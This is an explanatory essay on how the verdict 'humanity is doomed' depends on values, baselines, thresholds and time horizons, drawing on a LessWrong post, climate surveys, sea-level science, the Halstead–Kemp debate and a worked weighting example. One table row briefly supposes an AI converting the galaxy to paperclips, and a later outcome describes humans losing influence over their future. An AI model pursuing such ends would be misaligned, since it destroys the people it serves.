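# Degrees of doom: how the verdict "doomed" depends on which outcomes one values

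## What do people mean by "doomed"?

In discussions of humanity's long-run future, "doom" is an informal name for a range of very bad outcomes. It can mean the loss of particular places and ways of life, the deaths of billions, human extinction, or a future in which people survive but little of value does. Writers on climate change, nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI) all use the word, often without saying which of these they mean.

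Suppose that by 2500 the sea has covered today's coasts. Several billion people live inland, healthy and richer than people are now, but they will never settle anywhere but Earth. Three people living today accept this forecast. Mara, who grew up in a fishing town, thinks it describes doom because the whole way of life she knew is gone. Tom sees no doom because he cares above all that humanity carries on. Ines had hoped that humanity would spread to other stars and last for billions of years. To her, permanent confinement to one planet is doom even if people there are rich, and the flooded coasts have little to do with her verdict.

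The three agree about the outcome, meaning the future described without calling it good or bad. They disagree about the verdict, the judgment that someone or something is doomed, so more facts about the year 2500 would not settle their argument.

Arguments about whether humanity is doomed often use three terms. A global catastrophe is an event that seriously damages human well-being worldwide, though humanity may recover from it. The term has no sharp boundary, but by a common rule of thumb, an influenza pandemic that killed ten million people would qualify and an earthquake that killed ten thousand would not. Human extinction is the death of all humans, leaving no successors. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other event that permanently destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had.

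Probability here usually means a degree of belief, since there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), notes that betting odds could stand in for such an estimate on other subjects, but that nobody sensible would bet on human extinction, because a winner could never be paid. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 10 percent chance of losing everything therefore has the same expected loss as the certain loss of a tenth, though only the first could lead to a future that most people would call doom.

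### Five senses of the word

*Disambiguating Doom*, a 2010 post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the long-run future, lists five properties that might each qualify an event as doom:

- Mass death: billions of people die, or some number comparable to the number alive.
- Extinction: no humans survive.
- Loss of the future's value: a significant fraction of the moral value that the future could have held, perhaps all of it, never comes about.
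- Few future observers: the total number of observers who ever exist ends up not much larger than the number who have existed already. The doomsday argument is a piece of statistical reasoning that predicts this outcome, on the assumption that we are typical of all the observers who will ever live.
- No visible expansion: Earth never colonizes the stars or does anything else that others could see from far away. The great filter is whatever stops nearly all life from getting that far, and it would explain why we see no one else out there.

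Most of the post consists of examples, several of them playful, of events that count as doom in one sense but not in another. In these examples, "extinction" means only that no humans are left, even if something else takes their place.

| Imagined event | Doom in the sense of | Not doom in the sense of |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear war kills billions, and humanity recovers | mass death | any of the other four |
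| Humans die out, and cockroaches or alien colonists build something better | extinction | loss of value |
| A dystopia lasts forever | loss of value | extinction; few observers |
| Everyone lives forever and nobody has children | few observers | extinction |
| An AI converts the galaxy to paperclips | extinction; loss of value | no visible expansion |
| Humanity turns inward because that is what it truly wants | no visible expansion | extinction; loss of value |
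| People become a different and more exciting kind of observer, outside the group that the doomsday argument counts | few observers | loss of value |
| Space travel turns out to be impossible | no visible expansion | few observers |

The post's category of mass death is less distinct than some of the others because it has no time limit. The post lists aging alongside nuclear war as an example, and one reader objected that billions of deaths had already "happened during the 20th century". Nearly everyone now alive will be dead in 120 years, but few people would call that doom, because others will have gradually replaced them. The definition needs a time limit, perhaps a decade, to distinguish mass death from ordinary mortality.

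Once a time window is specified, the claim that mass death need not lead to the other outcomes has some historical support. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of medieval Europe's people without bringing down European civilization, and readers of the post argued at length over whether it had changed much. But the comparison is limited because the plague came in waves, hit some regions far less than others, and struck farming societies that had no power grids or global supply chains to lose.

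"Extinction" also has several meanings. The post offers variants in which no human-like life survives, or no sentient life, or no intelligent life, and a commenter protested that these were "vastly different things". Sentient creatures might not resemble humans, for example, and intelligent machines might not be sentient. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats the difference as morally important, because the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if successors shared the intelligence and sentience that make humans special.

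Whether a future has few observers depends on what one counts. The childless immortals are few individuals, but together they live through a vast number of moments. If one counts moments of experience, their future is no longer small, and the post concedes that it is then hard to find a case of "few" without extinction. A small number of observers is also not obviously bad, since the immortals might be perfectly happy.

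People with opposite values could agree on whether a future involved mass death, extinction, few observers or no visible expansion. But nobody can say whether value has been lost without first deciding what is valuable. A commenter complained that many of the forum's readers did not believe in morals and would need some other explanation. Another replied that people who disagree about what morality ultimately is would still feel the same ordinary repugnance at a worthless future. That may be true, but Mara, Tom and Ines are not equally repelled by the same future.

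### What every verdict fixes

Outside philosophy, many people agree that humanity is doomed. In *Climate emotions, thoughts, and plans among US adolescents and young adults*, Lewandowski, Clayton and colleagues (2024) asked 15,793 Americans aged 16 to 25 which of a list of thoughts climate change gave them, and 62.9 percent endorsed "Humanity is doomed." The respondents came from online panels and were not a representative sample, although the researchers weighted the answers by age, sex and race. Hannah Ritchie's *Young people feel like they have no future due to climate change* describes an earlier survey of 10,000 people of the same ages in ten countries, in which 56 percent agreed that humanity was doomed.

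It is hard to know what the respondents were agreeing to, because "humanity is doomed" specifies only who is doomed. Nobody can check or dispute a verdict of doom without knowing which outcome the speaker expects, whose values count, what baseline and threshold are used to measure the loss, how likely that outcome is, and by when it would happen.

Even professional warnings can leave the outcome vague. The Doomsday Clock is a symbolic clock on which midnight stands for disaster, and since January 2026 it has stood at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. The opening paragraph of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), which announced the setting, uses "global disaster", "catastrophe", "apocalyptic dangers" and "existential risks" without distinguishing between them. The University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained* describes the clock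 as a measure of how close humanity is to self-destruction. According to *Doomsday clock now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), a report by the local television station WRTV, midnight is the point at which humans have made Earth uninhabitable. A war that killed a billion people would count as midnight if midnight means a global catastrophe, but not if it means an uninhabitable planet.

A doomed outcome also has to be an outcome for somebody. Bostrom separates "endurable" risks, which victims can recover from or learn to cope with, from "terminal" ones, which annihilate or permanently cripple them. He applies the distinction to individuals, local populations and the whole world. For one person, a terminal outcome might be death, permanent severe brain damage or a life sentence in prison. So a person or a town can be doomed even when the world as a whole is doing fairly well.

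Whether a forecast amounts to doom depends partly on whose values one judges it by. The climate scientist Adam Schlosser, interviewed for MIT's *Will climate change drive humans extinct or destroy civilization?* (2023), puts the chance of human extinction from climate change at "very low, if not zero", but also calls rising seas an existential threat to island nations. He is judging the same forecast first for humanity as a whole and then for those nations. Similarly, in the American survey, 62.9 percent of respondents agreed that humanity was doomed, but only 57.5 percent endorsed "The things I value most will be destroyed". At least one respondent in twenty therefore accepted that humanity was doomed without accepting that what they most valued would be destroyed. The gap is small and might be partly due to the phrasing, but it is a reason not to treat the two statements as equivalent.

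The baseline is the future, or the present, against which one measures a loss, and the loss threshold, written α, is the fraction of value that must go before the word "doom" applies. Invented numbers show how much turns on them. Let today's world be worth 100 units, the future with the drowned coasts 120, and the best attainable future 1,000. Measured against today, the drowned-coast future is a gain of 20 percent. Measured against the best attainable future, it is a loss of

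1 − 120/1,000 = 0.88,

or 88 percent. With α at one half, Ines can call it doom. If she raises α to 0.9 she can't, although she has changed her mind about nothing except where the word begins.

Any such cutoff sorts many different futures into two groups. In *Climate Change: We're Not Literally Doomed, but…*, climate scientist Kate Marvel finds this unhelpful. She does not expect climate change to make humans extinct, but she also thinks that if the best entry in your diary for a day is "FAILED TO GO EXTINCT", it was probably not a good day. She would rather people look at the space between "everything is fine" and "we're doomed", where most of the decisions are.

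Lewandowski and colleagues asked people to rate on a five-point scale how much climate change made them think each thought, and counted answers of "moderately" or higher as endorsement. The ten-country survey had mostly asked for a yes or a no, so comparing its 56 percent with the later 62.9 percent can't show whether belief in doom has grown. Neither figure is an estimate of how likely doom is, because a person can have a frightening thought often and still consider it improbable.

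In ordinary English a doomed person has no way out, so the word suggests near certainty, but many people who use it do not seem to mean that. In the same American survey, 72.8 percent said that they were likely to vote for candidates who support aggressive climate policy. Since 62.9 and 72.8 add up to well over 100, more than a third of the sample must have given both answers. Some of them may have wanted only to reduce the harm, but many probably meant "in grave danger" by "doomed". Similarly, in the AI debate, a parent in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, a post about living with the expectation of catastrophe, does not know whether a baby daughter will reach adolescence, and in the next sentence calls the world she was born into "doomed".

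Researchers can fall into a similar habit when they ask whether climate change "is" an existential risk and expect a yes or no. *Existential Change*, a chapter on climate change and the study of existential risk, calls this question misguided, partly because a threat to our collective existence is a matter of likelihood. A "yes" could mean a 1 percent chance or a 60 percent chance, which call for different responses.

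### Why the time horizon matters

If "doomed" comes with no date, it applies to everyone. Marvel writes that we are each doomed simply because we are alive. The same is true of the species. One reader of *Disambiguating Doom* responded to its distinctions by saying that doom is inevitable, and referred the other readers to the ultimate fate of the universe.

Cosmologists cannot yet say exactly what that fate is. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), the standard model predicts a Big Freeze, in which space keeps expanding exponentially, but the outcome depends on properties of dark energy and dark matter that observations have not yet determined. In a universe that keeps expanding, the last black holes would evaporate after roughly 10^100 years, according to a 2010s estimate reported in *Cosmology and Philosophy* (2025). *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025) calculates a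 much earlier end. It takes recent measurements suggesting that dark energy changes over time and fits them with a model in which the expansion stops and reverses. With the best-fitting values, the universe collapses in a "big crunch" about 20 billion years from now. That date depends on one model, and the measurements still need to be confirmed.

On either account, the probability that humans eventually die out is 1 or negligibly less. The verdict "doomed" is then true of every possible species under every possible policy, so it can't guide anyone's choices. It becomes informative when the speaker adds a date.

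The date can also reverse the verdict long before cosmology comes into it. Imagine that humanity runs a constant one-in-10,000 risk of extinction each year. The chance of extinction within *T* years is then

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*T*.

Over a century this comes to about 1 percent, over 10,000 years to about 63 percent, and over 100,000 years to more than 99.99 percent. From these figures, one person could conclude that humanity is almost certainly safe and another that it is almost certainly doomed, without either making a mistake in the arithmetic. The real risk need not stay constant. If people could reduce it fast enough, the total would level off well below 100 percent for as long as the universe stayed habitable.

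Greaves would not count humanity's extinction as an existential catastrophe, in any sense that matters for decisions, if it came only with the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains. She counts extinction as catastrophic only if it is early, or "premature". This answers readers who say that doom is inevitable, but it makes the verdict depend on how long humanity could have lasted. If the universe were going to end in a big crunch in 20 billion years, and humanity died out after 15 billion, it would have had three quarters of the time available to it. If the universe were going to stay habitable for vastly longer, extinction on the same date would mean that humanity missed nearly all of its possible future.

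## Can coastal life be doomed while humanity is not?

The drowned coasts in Mara's forecast follow partly from physics. Sea level responds to heat so slowly that today's warming will still be raising it long after everyone now alive has died. Coastal life is therefore a good test of whether one form of human life can be doomed over a period that humanity will very probably survive.

### Why the sea keeps rising

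Warming raises the sea mainly because water expands as it heats and ice on land melts or slides into the ocean. Both processes lag far behind air temperature. Ice sheets take a long time to melt, and heat takes a long time to reach deep water, according to RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists. If the air stopped warming tomorrow, the deep ocean would keep warming, and the ice sheets would keep shrinking because they would still be too big for the new climate.

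The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the United Nations, expects seawater, which expands as it warms, to start contracting about 2,000 years after emissions stop. The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica respond even more slowly, so under most scenarios the sea keeps rising for 10,000 years.

The retreat of an ice sheet can also cause further retreat. Melting lowers the surface into warmer air, where it melts faster. Where the ice rests on bedrock below sea level that slopes down inland, retreat leaves the edge of the ice in deeper water, where the ice is thicker and flows out faster. *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets* (Stokes, Bamber and colleagues, 2025) describes both feedbacks and notes that ice lost over centuries or millennia takes tens of thousands of years to grow back. Robert DeConto, a co-author, warns in Polar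 Journal that some of it may not return until the next ice age, even if Earth cools to its preindustrial temperature.

The IPCC projects the following rises in average sea level:

| Period | Low | Intermediate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 0.28–0.55 m (very low emissions) | 0.44–0.76 m (intermediate emissions) | 0.63–1.01 m (very high emissions) |
| By 2150 | 0.37–0.86 m (very low emissions) | 0.66–1.33 m (intermediate emissions) | 0.98–1.88 m (very high emissions) |
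| By 2300 | 0.3–3.1 m (low emissions) | too few simulations | 1.7–6.8 m (very high emissions) |
| Over 2,000 years | 2–3 m (1.5°C of warming) | 2–6 m (2°C) | 19–22 m (5°C) |

The panel has medium confidence in the figures for 2100 and 2150 and low confidence in the later ones. It cannot rule out a rise of nearly 2 meters by 2100 under very high emissions, or of 16 meters by 2300 if tall ice cliffs at the edge of Antarctica start to collapse under their own weight. Scientists still disagree about whether the cliffs would collapse this way.

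John Halstead, who researched climate change for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, says current policies would raise the sea level by about 10 meters over 10,000 years. The geological record makes this plausible. About 3 million years ago, when the world was 2.5 to 4°C warmer than in the nineteenth century, the sea was very likely 5 to 25 meters higher than now. Around 125,000 years ago, when the world was only about as warm as it is today or will soon be, the sea was 5 to 10 meters higher than now, according to the IPCC. Stokes and colleagues give a wider range of 2 to 9 meters because some newer evidence from the Bahamas suggests a smaller rise.

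Stokes and colleagues conclude that even the present 1.2°C of warming, if it lasts, will probably raise sea levels by several meters over the coming centuries. They suggest that the safe limit for the ice sheets is close to 1°C, possibly lower, but they call this a hypothesis because few researchers have modeled how ice sheets would respond to temperatures below today's.

Much of the eventual rise still depends on what people do. If current policies continue, the greenhouse gases emitted between 2020 and 2090 will add about 0.8 meters to sea level by 2300, and very strict cuts could avoid about 0.6 meters of that. Whether coastal land is doomed therefore depends on its height. If the IPCC's long-range figures are right, the sea will cover the lowest two meters of today's coast within 2,000 years even with only 1.5°C of warming, unless people hold it back. The fate of land ten meters up depends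 largely on future emissions.

### Who lives in the way

About 40 percent of the world's people live within 100 kilometers of a coast, according to *The coming perfect storm* (Day, Hall and colleagues, 2023). Many of them live on high ground, so elevation is a better guide to how many are exposed to rising seas. Stokes and colleagues cite estimates that one billion people live less than 10 meters above sea level and about 230 million live within 1 meter of it.

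Counts of people living below the high-tide line are very sensitive to small errors. *Global coastal exposure patterns by coastal type from 1950 to 2050* (2025) puts the number at 44.9 million in 2020, ignoring any sea walls. The count rises to 83.4 million if the waterline is half a meter higher and falls to 24.6 million if it is half a meter lower.

Seeger and Minderhoud (2026), in *Sea level much higher than assumed in most coastal hazard assessments*, found that more than 99 percent of the assessments they checked mishandled sea-level and land-height data. Most assumed a sea level instead of using measurements. According to the University of Cologne, where Seeger works, the sea in the worst-affected regions, such as Southeast Asia and the Indo-Pacific, is 1 to 1.5 meters higher than earlier assessments assumed. Nature Asia (2026) reports that, on the corrected figures, a further meter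 of rise would put up to 37 percent more land below sea level than previously estimated and affect 77 to 132 million people.

This newest count is well below the older figure of 230 million, probably because researchers use different elevation maps and different waterlines, such as average sea level or high tide. The climate scientist Bob Kopp told the news site Gizmodo that the study's technical point is important but its wider significance is easy to overstate. PreventionWeb notes that the study leaves out coastal protection, so it can't predict which places will flood.

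In many places the land is also sinking. *Subsidence more than doubles sea-level rise today along densely populated coasts* (2026) finds that this sinking matters more to people on crowded coasts than the rise of the ocean itself.

The largest of these figures, a billion people, is about an eighth of the world's population. Losing all the land they live on would be an enormous disaster, but most people already live on higher ground.

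### What defenses and relocation can save

People often stay on land that has fallen below sea level. During the twentieth century, parts of Tokyo sank by more than 4 meters, and parts of Shanghai, Bangkok, Jakarta and New Orleans sank by 2 or 3. Most residents of Tokyo and Jakarta stayed. They built and improved sea walls, added pumps, and then reclaimed or raised land. In one set of projections, coastal floods affect 57 to 212 million people a year by 2100 if defenses stay as they are, and 11 to 85 million if people keep raising them.

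Walls also create danger, because people feel safe behind them and build more there. When the defenses of New Orleans failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, more than 1,800 people died.

The speed of sea level rise may limit coastal defenses more than its height. Large defenses take decades to plan and build, and the IPCC has suggested that a rise of 10 to 20 millimeters a year would make it hard to keep up. The sea rose by 4.5 millimeters in 2023. Stokes and colleagues think the rate could pass 10 millimeters a year as early as 2100 if the recent acceleration continues.

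Averaged over 2,000 years, a rise of 2 to 6 meters is 1 to 3 millimeters a year, which is slower than today. People will replace most buildings many times in that period, so a city could gradually move uphill without anyone having to flee. At 5°C of warming, the average would be about 10 millimeters a year over the same period. But the sea could rise dangerously faster than average at times. As the last ice age ended, it rose by 3.5 to 4 meters in one century, about ten times the present rate. There were more ice sheets to melt then, so this episode shows how fast melting ice can raise the sea but isn't a forecast.

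Atolls, which are rings of low coral islands, have much less room to adapt. An atoll can become uninhabitable long before the sea permanently covers it, because waves flood homes and salt gets into the groundwater. Coral reefs, which break the waves and supply the sand that the islands are made of, are already deteriorating. How much land a community can lose and still cope depends on the place. On Rangiroa, in French Polynesia, people might cope with losing a fifth of the most crowded islands by moving elsewhere on the ring. In Malé, the capital of the Maldives, buildings already cover the whole island, so losing even a tenth of it could be severe.

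Countries with land away from the coast can move people inland as the sea rises. Durham University's *1.5°C target too high for polar ice sheets and sea level rise* gives the example of Belize, which moved its capital inland long ago, but whose largest city would be under water after 1 meter of rise. Belize would lose a great deal but would still have a territory and a government. Atoll states have no inland areas, so their people would have to move to another country.

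If such a move went well, all the islanders might survive and many might be richer. They would still lose the graves and the fishing grounds, and their knowledge of local reefs and weather would be of little use in a suburb of Brisbane. Outsiders can't easily say how much of this loss is acceptable, because that depends on what the islanders value. The islanders might also lose their state. Under international law, a state normally needs a territory and a permanent population, but no state has yet lost all its land to the sea, so nobody knows for certain what would follow.

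Defenses can also save people without saving their way of life. Suppose engineers protected Mara's home town with a wall 10 meters high. Her family could keep their house, but the beach would be gone and the harbor might be useless. An official would record the town as saved, but Mara might reasonably say that the place she cared about had been doomed.

### Whose existence is under threat?

Scientists often call rising seas an "existential threat", but the meaning depends on whose existence is threatened. Stokes and colleagues use the phrase for the world's coastal populations. ICCI's *Returning Closer to 1°C or Below is Essential for Polar Ice Sheets* (2025), a summary of their paper, applies it to coastal communities and "several low-lying nations". Most people on the coast could move, but their communities might not survive the move. Neither source means that everyone there will die.

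Adam Schlosser, the climate scientist who called warming an existential threat to island nations, told MIT that people who ask about the end of the world may be asking about the end of *their* world. He would answer differently for the northeastern United States than for an island nation or the coastal plains of Bangladesh. He ranks climate change well below nuclear war and pandemics as a risk to humanity's existence. He understands that people use stronger language to get others to pay attention, but he worries that it distorts the picture a little.

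Gizmodo's *Is Climate Change an Existential Threat?* put the question to five experts, and they did not share a definition:

- Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, takes the word literally, as a threat to existence. He objects to definitions that include humanity "lingering on in a very diminished form", although he thinks we should care about that outcome too.
- The climatologist Michael Mann means a threat to civilization. He thinks extinction is very unlikely in all but the most severe scenarios.
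- Kennedy Mbeva, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, keeps the strict sense for humanity as a whole but accepts that small island states face an existential threat of their own. Some Pacific islands are already discussing migration with countries such as Australia.
- The psychologist Renée Lertzman means that climate change makes people question who they are and what a good life is.
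- The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò means a threat to humanity and human society, which arises mostly from the way political systems fail to protect people from environmental damage.

Baum has a good case about the word "existential". If it covers every severe decline, a listener can no longer tell from it whether anything will cease to exist. But by his literal standard, the word fits the islands best, because a state with no land might stop existing, whereas the rising sea does not threaten the existence of humanity. The phrase is misleading mainly when a speaker starts with the threat to the islands and then describes it as a threat to "us", meaning humanity.

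### Could climate change end humanity as well?

Sea-level rise alone will not kill everyone, but climate change has other effects. In research from 2022, Halstead built several models of the risk that these effects would directly cause human extinction, and he struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time.

Under the policies of 2022, Halstead expected about 2.7°C of warming, with a roughly 5 percent chance of reaching 4°C and a well below 1 percent chance of reaching 6°C. Economic models that add up the damage sector by sector put the cost of 4°C at around 5 percent of world output, at a time when average incomes would be several times today's. Halstead concedes that these models leave out some important costs and that a significant fraction of poor countries might be worse off than they are now. But he finds no plausible way for such losses to lead to extinction.

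The most plausible way Halstead can find for warming to doom humanity is a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming feeds on itself until the planet is uninhabitable. Judging by models, this would take a carbon dioxide concentration of at least 3,000 parts per million. The concentration was about 415 in 2022, and Halstead argues that there is too little recoverable fossil fuel to come close to the threshold.

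Luke Kemp, who studies global catastrophic risk, is much less confident. In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (2023), he says that we do not know whether ecological breakdown could lead to extinction, because researchers have studied the most dangerous cases least. In one survey, more than 60 percent of IPCC authors expected at least 3°C of warming by the end of the century, yet fewer than 10 percent of the mentions of temperature rise in IPCC reports concern warming that high.

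Kemp cites an estimate that, if greenhouse gases reached 700 parts per million, the chance of passing 6°C this century would be about 10 percent, or slightly less on newer evidence. This estimate assumes that the gases reach a fairly high level, while Halstead's also accounts for how likely that is, so the two need not conflict. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can forecast emissions. Halstead thinks cheap clean energy has made the worst pathways very unlikely. Kemp agrees that they have become less likely, but cites a study in which plausible economic growth gave a chance of more than 35 percent of exceeding the worst standard scenario.

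Halstead and Kemp also interpret the distant past differently. Halstead notes that Earth has been 17°C hotter several times without all life dying, and that none of the hot or rapidly warming periods of the last 145 million years caused ecological disaster. Kemp cites research suggesting that 5.2°C of warming would probably cause a mass extinction. Both could be right, since some life survives any mass extinction. Neither finding directly shows what would happen to humans, who can grow food in greenhouses but depend on harvests and trade.

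Kemp's more important objection is that nobody should expect a single hazard to cause collapse or extinction by itself. The Mayan city of Caracol survived one drought with little sign of breakdown but fell into lasting crisis during a similar one, when war and inequality had already weakened it. He imagines a future in which governments cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, until a nuclear war stops the spraying. Temperatures then rise sharply, an escaped smallpox virus infects the hungry survivors, and the last human dies in New Zealand.

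In the chapter, Kemp criticizes MacAskill's book, though he does not name Halstead. In his view, MacAskill replaces the hard question of whether climate change could bring down civilization with the easier one of whether it would make large-scale farming impossible. He also rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe from climate change, arguing that even the best forecasters lose their accuracy beyond about a year. That objection would apply to Halstead's figures too.

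Halstead did consider indirect effects, though he has been charged with ignoring them. He modeled the risk that climate change would lead to a war between great powers, and his best guess for the chance of an indirect existential catastrophe was again about 1 in 100,000. He could not get the estimate above 1 in 1,000. He accepts that such numbers can seem more precise than they are, but argues that people who refuse to quantify a risk still make judgments about it, which are then harder to check. He adds that engineered viruses and nuclear weapons also have indirect effects, so counting such effects need not raise climate change's rank among the risks.

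Halstead has the stronger argument about the direct risk, and Kemp concedes most of it. He writes that no single hazard is likely to cause extinction directly, and that scientists consider a runaway greenhouse highly unlikely. Neither has a method for assessing the indirect risk that deserves much trust. In Kemp's story, the survivors might have lived if there had been no warming, but they might also have lived if there had been no war or no virus, so there is no single correct answer to how much of the risk is "from climate change".

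The IPCC does not include human extinction among the risks it names, as MIT points out, but this settles little because, as Kemp observes, the IPCC does not directly address catastrophe at all. Extinction from climate change does seem very unlikely, though nobody knows enough to put the chance at 1 in 100,000. Even if the chance were a hundred times higher than that, humanity would survive in 999 out of 1,000 futures, and the sea would keep rising in nearly all of them.

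### What "humanity is doomed" meant to young people

These estimates are hard to reconcile with a 2021 survey in ten countries, in which 56 percent of young people agreed that "humanity is doomed". If those who agreed expected extinction, they considered it tens of thousands of times more likely than Halstead did, and they disagreed with nearly every climate scientist.

The writer Scott Alexander discussed the result in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Kids And Climate Change*. He had not examined the survey's methods, and he suspected that some respondents had said yes because it seemed the right answer for a progressive person to give. But he thought many of them really did believe the world was doomed. Some of his readers had said they were seriously considering not having children because of climate change, and he believed them. Their statements are better evidence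 of sincerity than a survey answer, but they come from a few blog commenters, and a person can decide against having children without expecting everyone to die.

Alexander himself predicted that people in rich countries would carry on much as before, while several million people, most of them poor, would die in disasters that climate change had probably made worse. A respondent who expected this could have called it doom out of concern for the people who would die, or answered no because humanity would survive. Like the earlier survey, the later American one included no question about what respondents meant by "doomed", so neither can distinguish a young person who expects human extinction from one who expects to lose a home on the coast.

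## How do value weights change the verdict?

A single forecast might include the near-certain loss of today's coasts, a small chance of extinction, and several possibilities in between. Whether it amounts to doom depends on how much each loss matters to the person judging it. The short calculation below shows how, using invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Scoring one forecast

This example compares four possible outcomes on three features that people might care about. Each feature scores 1 if fully intact and 0 if completely lost.

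| Outcome | Probability | Coastal life | Human survival | Quality of the long future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thriving, with coasts | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Thriving, without coasts | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Disempowered survival | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Extinction | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In disempowered survival, humans live on but permanently lose any meaningful influence over their future.

The expected loss on a feature is 1 minus its average score, where each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Coastal life remains only in the top row, so its expected loss is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Humans die out only in the bottom row, so the expected loss on survival is 0.05. The quality of the long future has an average score of

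(0.05 × 1) + (0.75 × 1) + (0.15 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0) = 0.815,

which makes its expected loss 0.185.

A person's value weights are the shares of concern that he or she gives to the features, and they add up to 1. Multiplying each expected loss by its weight and adding the results gives

total loss = 0.95*c* + 0.05*s* + 0.185*q*,

where *c*, *s* and *q* are the weights on coastal life, survival and the long future. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, call this additive form the most common one in decision analysis with several objectives. The US Army used it to score about 100 of its bases for a 2005 study of which to close.

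Let the loss threshold α be one half, a value that Greaves considers reasonable, though she also suggests 90 percent. Mara, Tom and Ines, who disagreed earlier about the drowned coasts, might then judge this forecast as follows:

| Person | Coastal life | Survival | Long future | Total loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.78 | doomed |
| Tom | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | not doomed |
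| Ines | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.25 | not doomed |

Nearly all of Mara's total comes from the coasts, which contribute 0.76. Tom, who cares only about survival, sees a 5 percent loss in the same forecast.

To find where the verdict flips, suppose that coastal life has weight *c* and the other two features share the rest equally. The total loss is then

0.95*c* + (0.05 + 0.185)(1 − *c*)/2 = 0.1175 + 0.8325*c*,

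which reaches 0.5 when *c* is about 0.46. The split of the remaining weight makes only a modest difference. If it all goes to the long future, the flip comes at 0.41, and if it all goes to survival, at 0.5. So anyone who gives the coasts more than half of their concern must call this forecast doom, and anyone who gives them less than 0.41 must not.

Reversals like this also happen in ordinary policy work. A British government guide, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, works through an example in which option A beats option C by 85 points to 78.5. Raising the weight on one criterion from 50 to 60 percent, and lowering the weights on two others, puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. The guide advises further discussion when this happens, since the result shows which of people's disagreements matters.

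### Changing the baseline

Ines's verdict is surprising because she had called permanent confinement to Earth doom. The table gives thriving on Earth the highest score for the long future, but she would score it lower.

Suppose she measures against the best attainable future instead, and thinks that thriving on Earth would achieve a tenth of its value and disempowered survival a hundredth. The average score for the long future falls to

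(0.8 × 0.1) + (0.15 × 0.01) = 0.0815,

and the expected loss on that feature rises from 0.185 to about 0.92. With the same weights as before, Ines's total loss goes from 0.25 to 0.83, so she now counts the forecast as doom. Someone who weighted all three features equally would go from 0.40 to 0.64 and change sides too. Tom's loss is still 0.05, because survival is all he counts. None of the outcomes has become any less pleasant to live in.

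Many people find such a demanding baseline hard to accept. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)* finds it unintuitive to call a civilization "doomed" when everyone in it is flourishing, even if it spends its resources on other things. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object to definitions that put a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. They think few people would consider those outcomes morally equivalent.

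On Ines's scale, thriving inland loses 0.82 of the attainable value and extinction loses all of it. Both count as doom only because both losses are past the threshold, so she does not have to consider them equivalent. But she does need to explain what "attainable" means. If it includes a magnificent future with a one-in-a-billion chance of coming about, nearly every realistic forecast will count as doom, and her listeners will learn nothing from the word about how this forecast compares with others. Whether the best futures are so much better than merely good ones is a separate question.

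### A large expected loss or a probable large loss?

The calculation so far averages the loss over outcomes. Another test is how likely the loss is to exceed the threshold. For Mara, both tests give the same verdict. Her expected loss is 0.78, and in 95 percent of cases she loses at least 0.8 of what she values.

Someone who gives coasts a weight of 0.48 and each of the other two features 0.26 has an expected loss of 0.52, which is over the line, even though a loss of more than half is unlikely. In the most likely outcome, thriving without coasts, the loss is only 0.48. Only disempowerment or extinction would bring a loss of more than half, and their combined probability is 0.20.

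Conversely, if there is a 60 percent chance of losing 60 percent of all value and a 40 percent chance of losing nothing, the expected loss is only 36 percent, but a loss of more than half is more likely than not.

The probability test is closer to ordinary usage, in which "doomed" suggests near certainty. The average is more useful for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because the probability test doesn't distinguish between losing 51% of everything and losing all of it. Neither test requires the loss to be unavoidable. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Taboo P(doom)* notes that a "probability of doom" can mean either the chance that something bad will happen or the chance that it is already inevitable.

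### What does a weight measure?

Mara's weights seem to mean that coasts matter eight times as much as human survival, a claim that is incomplete until she specifies how much of each she is comparing. Decision analysts therefore use swing weights, which measure how much a person cares about the full change from the worst score on a feature to the best. In the British guide's example, a family buying a car may care about safety more than anything else, but safety should carry little weight if all the cars they are considering are about equally safe. Parnell and Trainor point out that weights based on importance alone have no mathematical definition.

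People often ignore the ranges anyway. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, observes that people readily say health is more important than money without asking how much of either is at stake. He cites a study of car safety devices in which people would pay only about 20 percent more to reduce the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000.

*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reviews studies of how far people adjust their weights when the range changes. On an index where 1 is the correct adjustment and 0 is none, two of the studies found an average of 0.34. How people are asked for their weights makes a large difference. Monat reports that in the experiments of *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, the index was 0.12 when people stated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between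 0.63 and 0.78 with explicit trade-offs.

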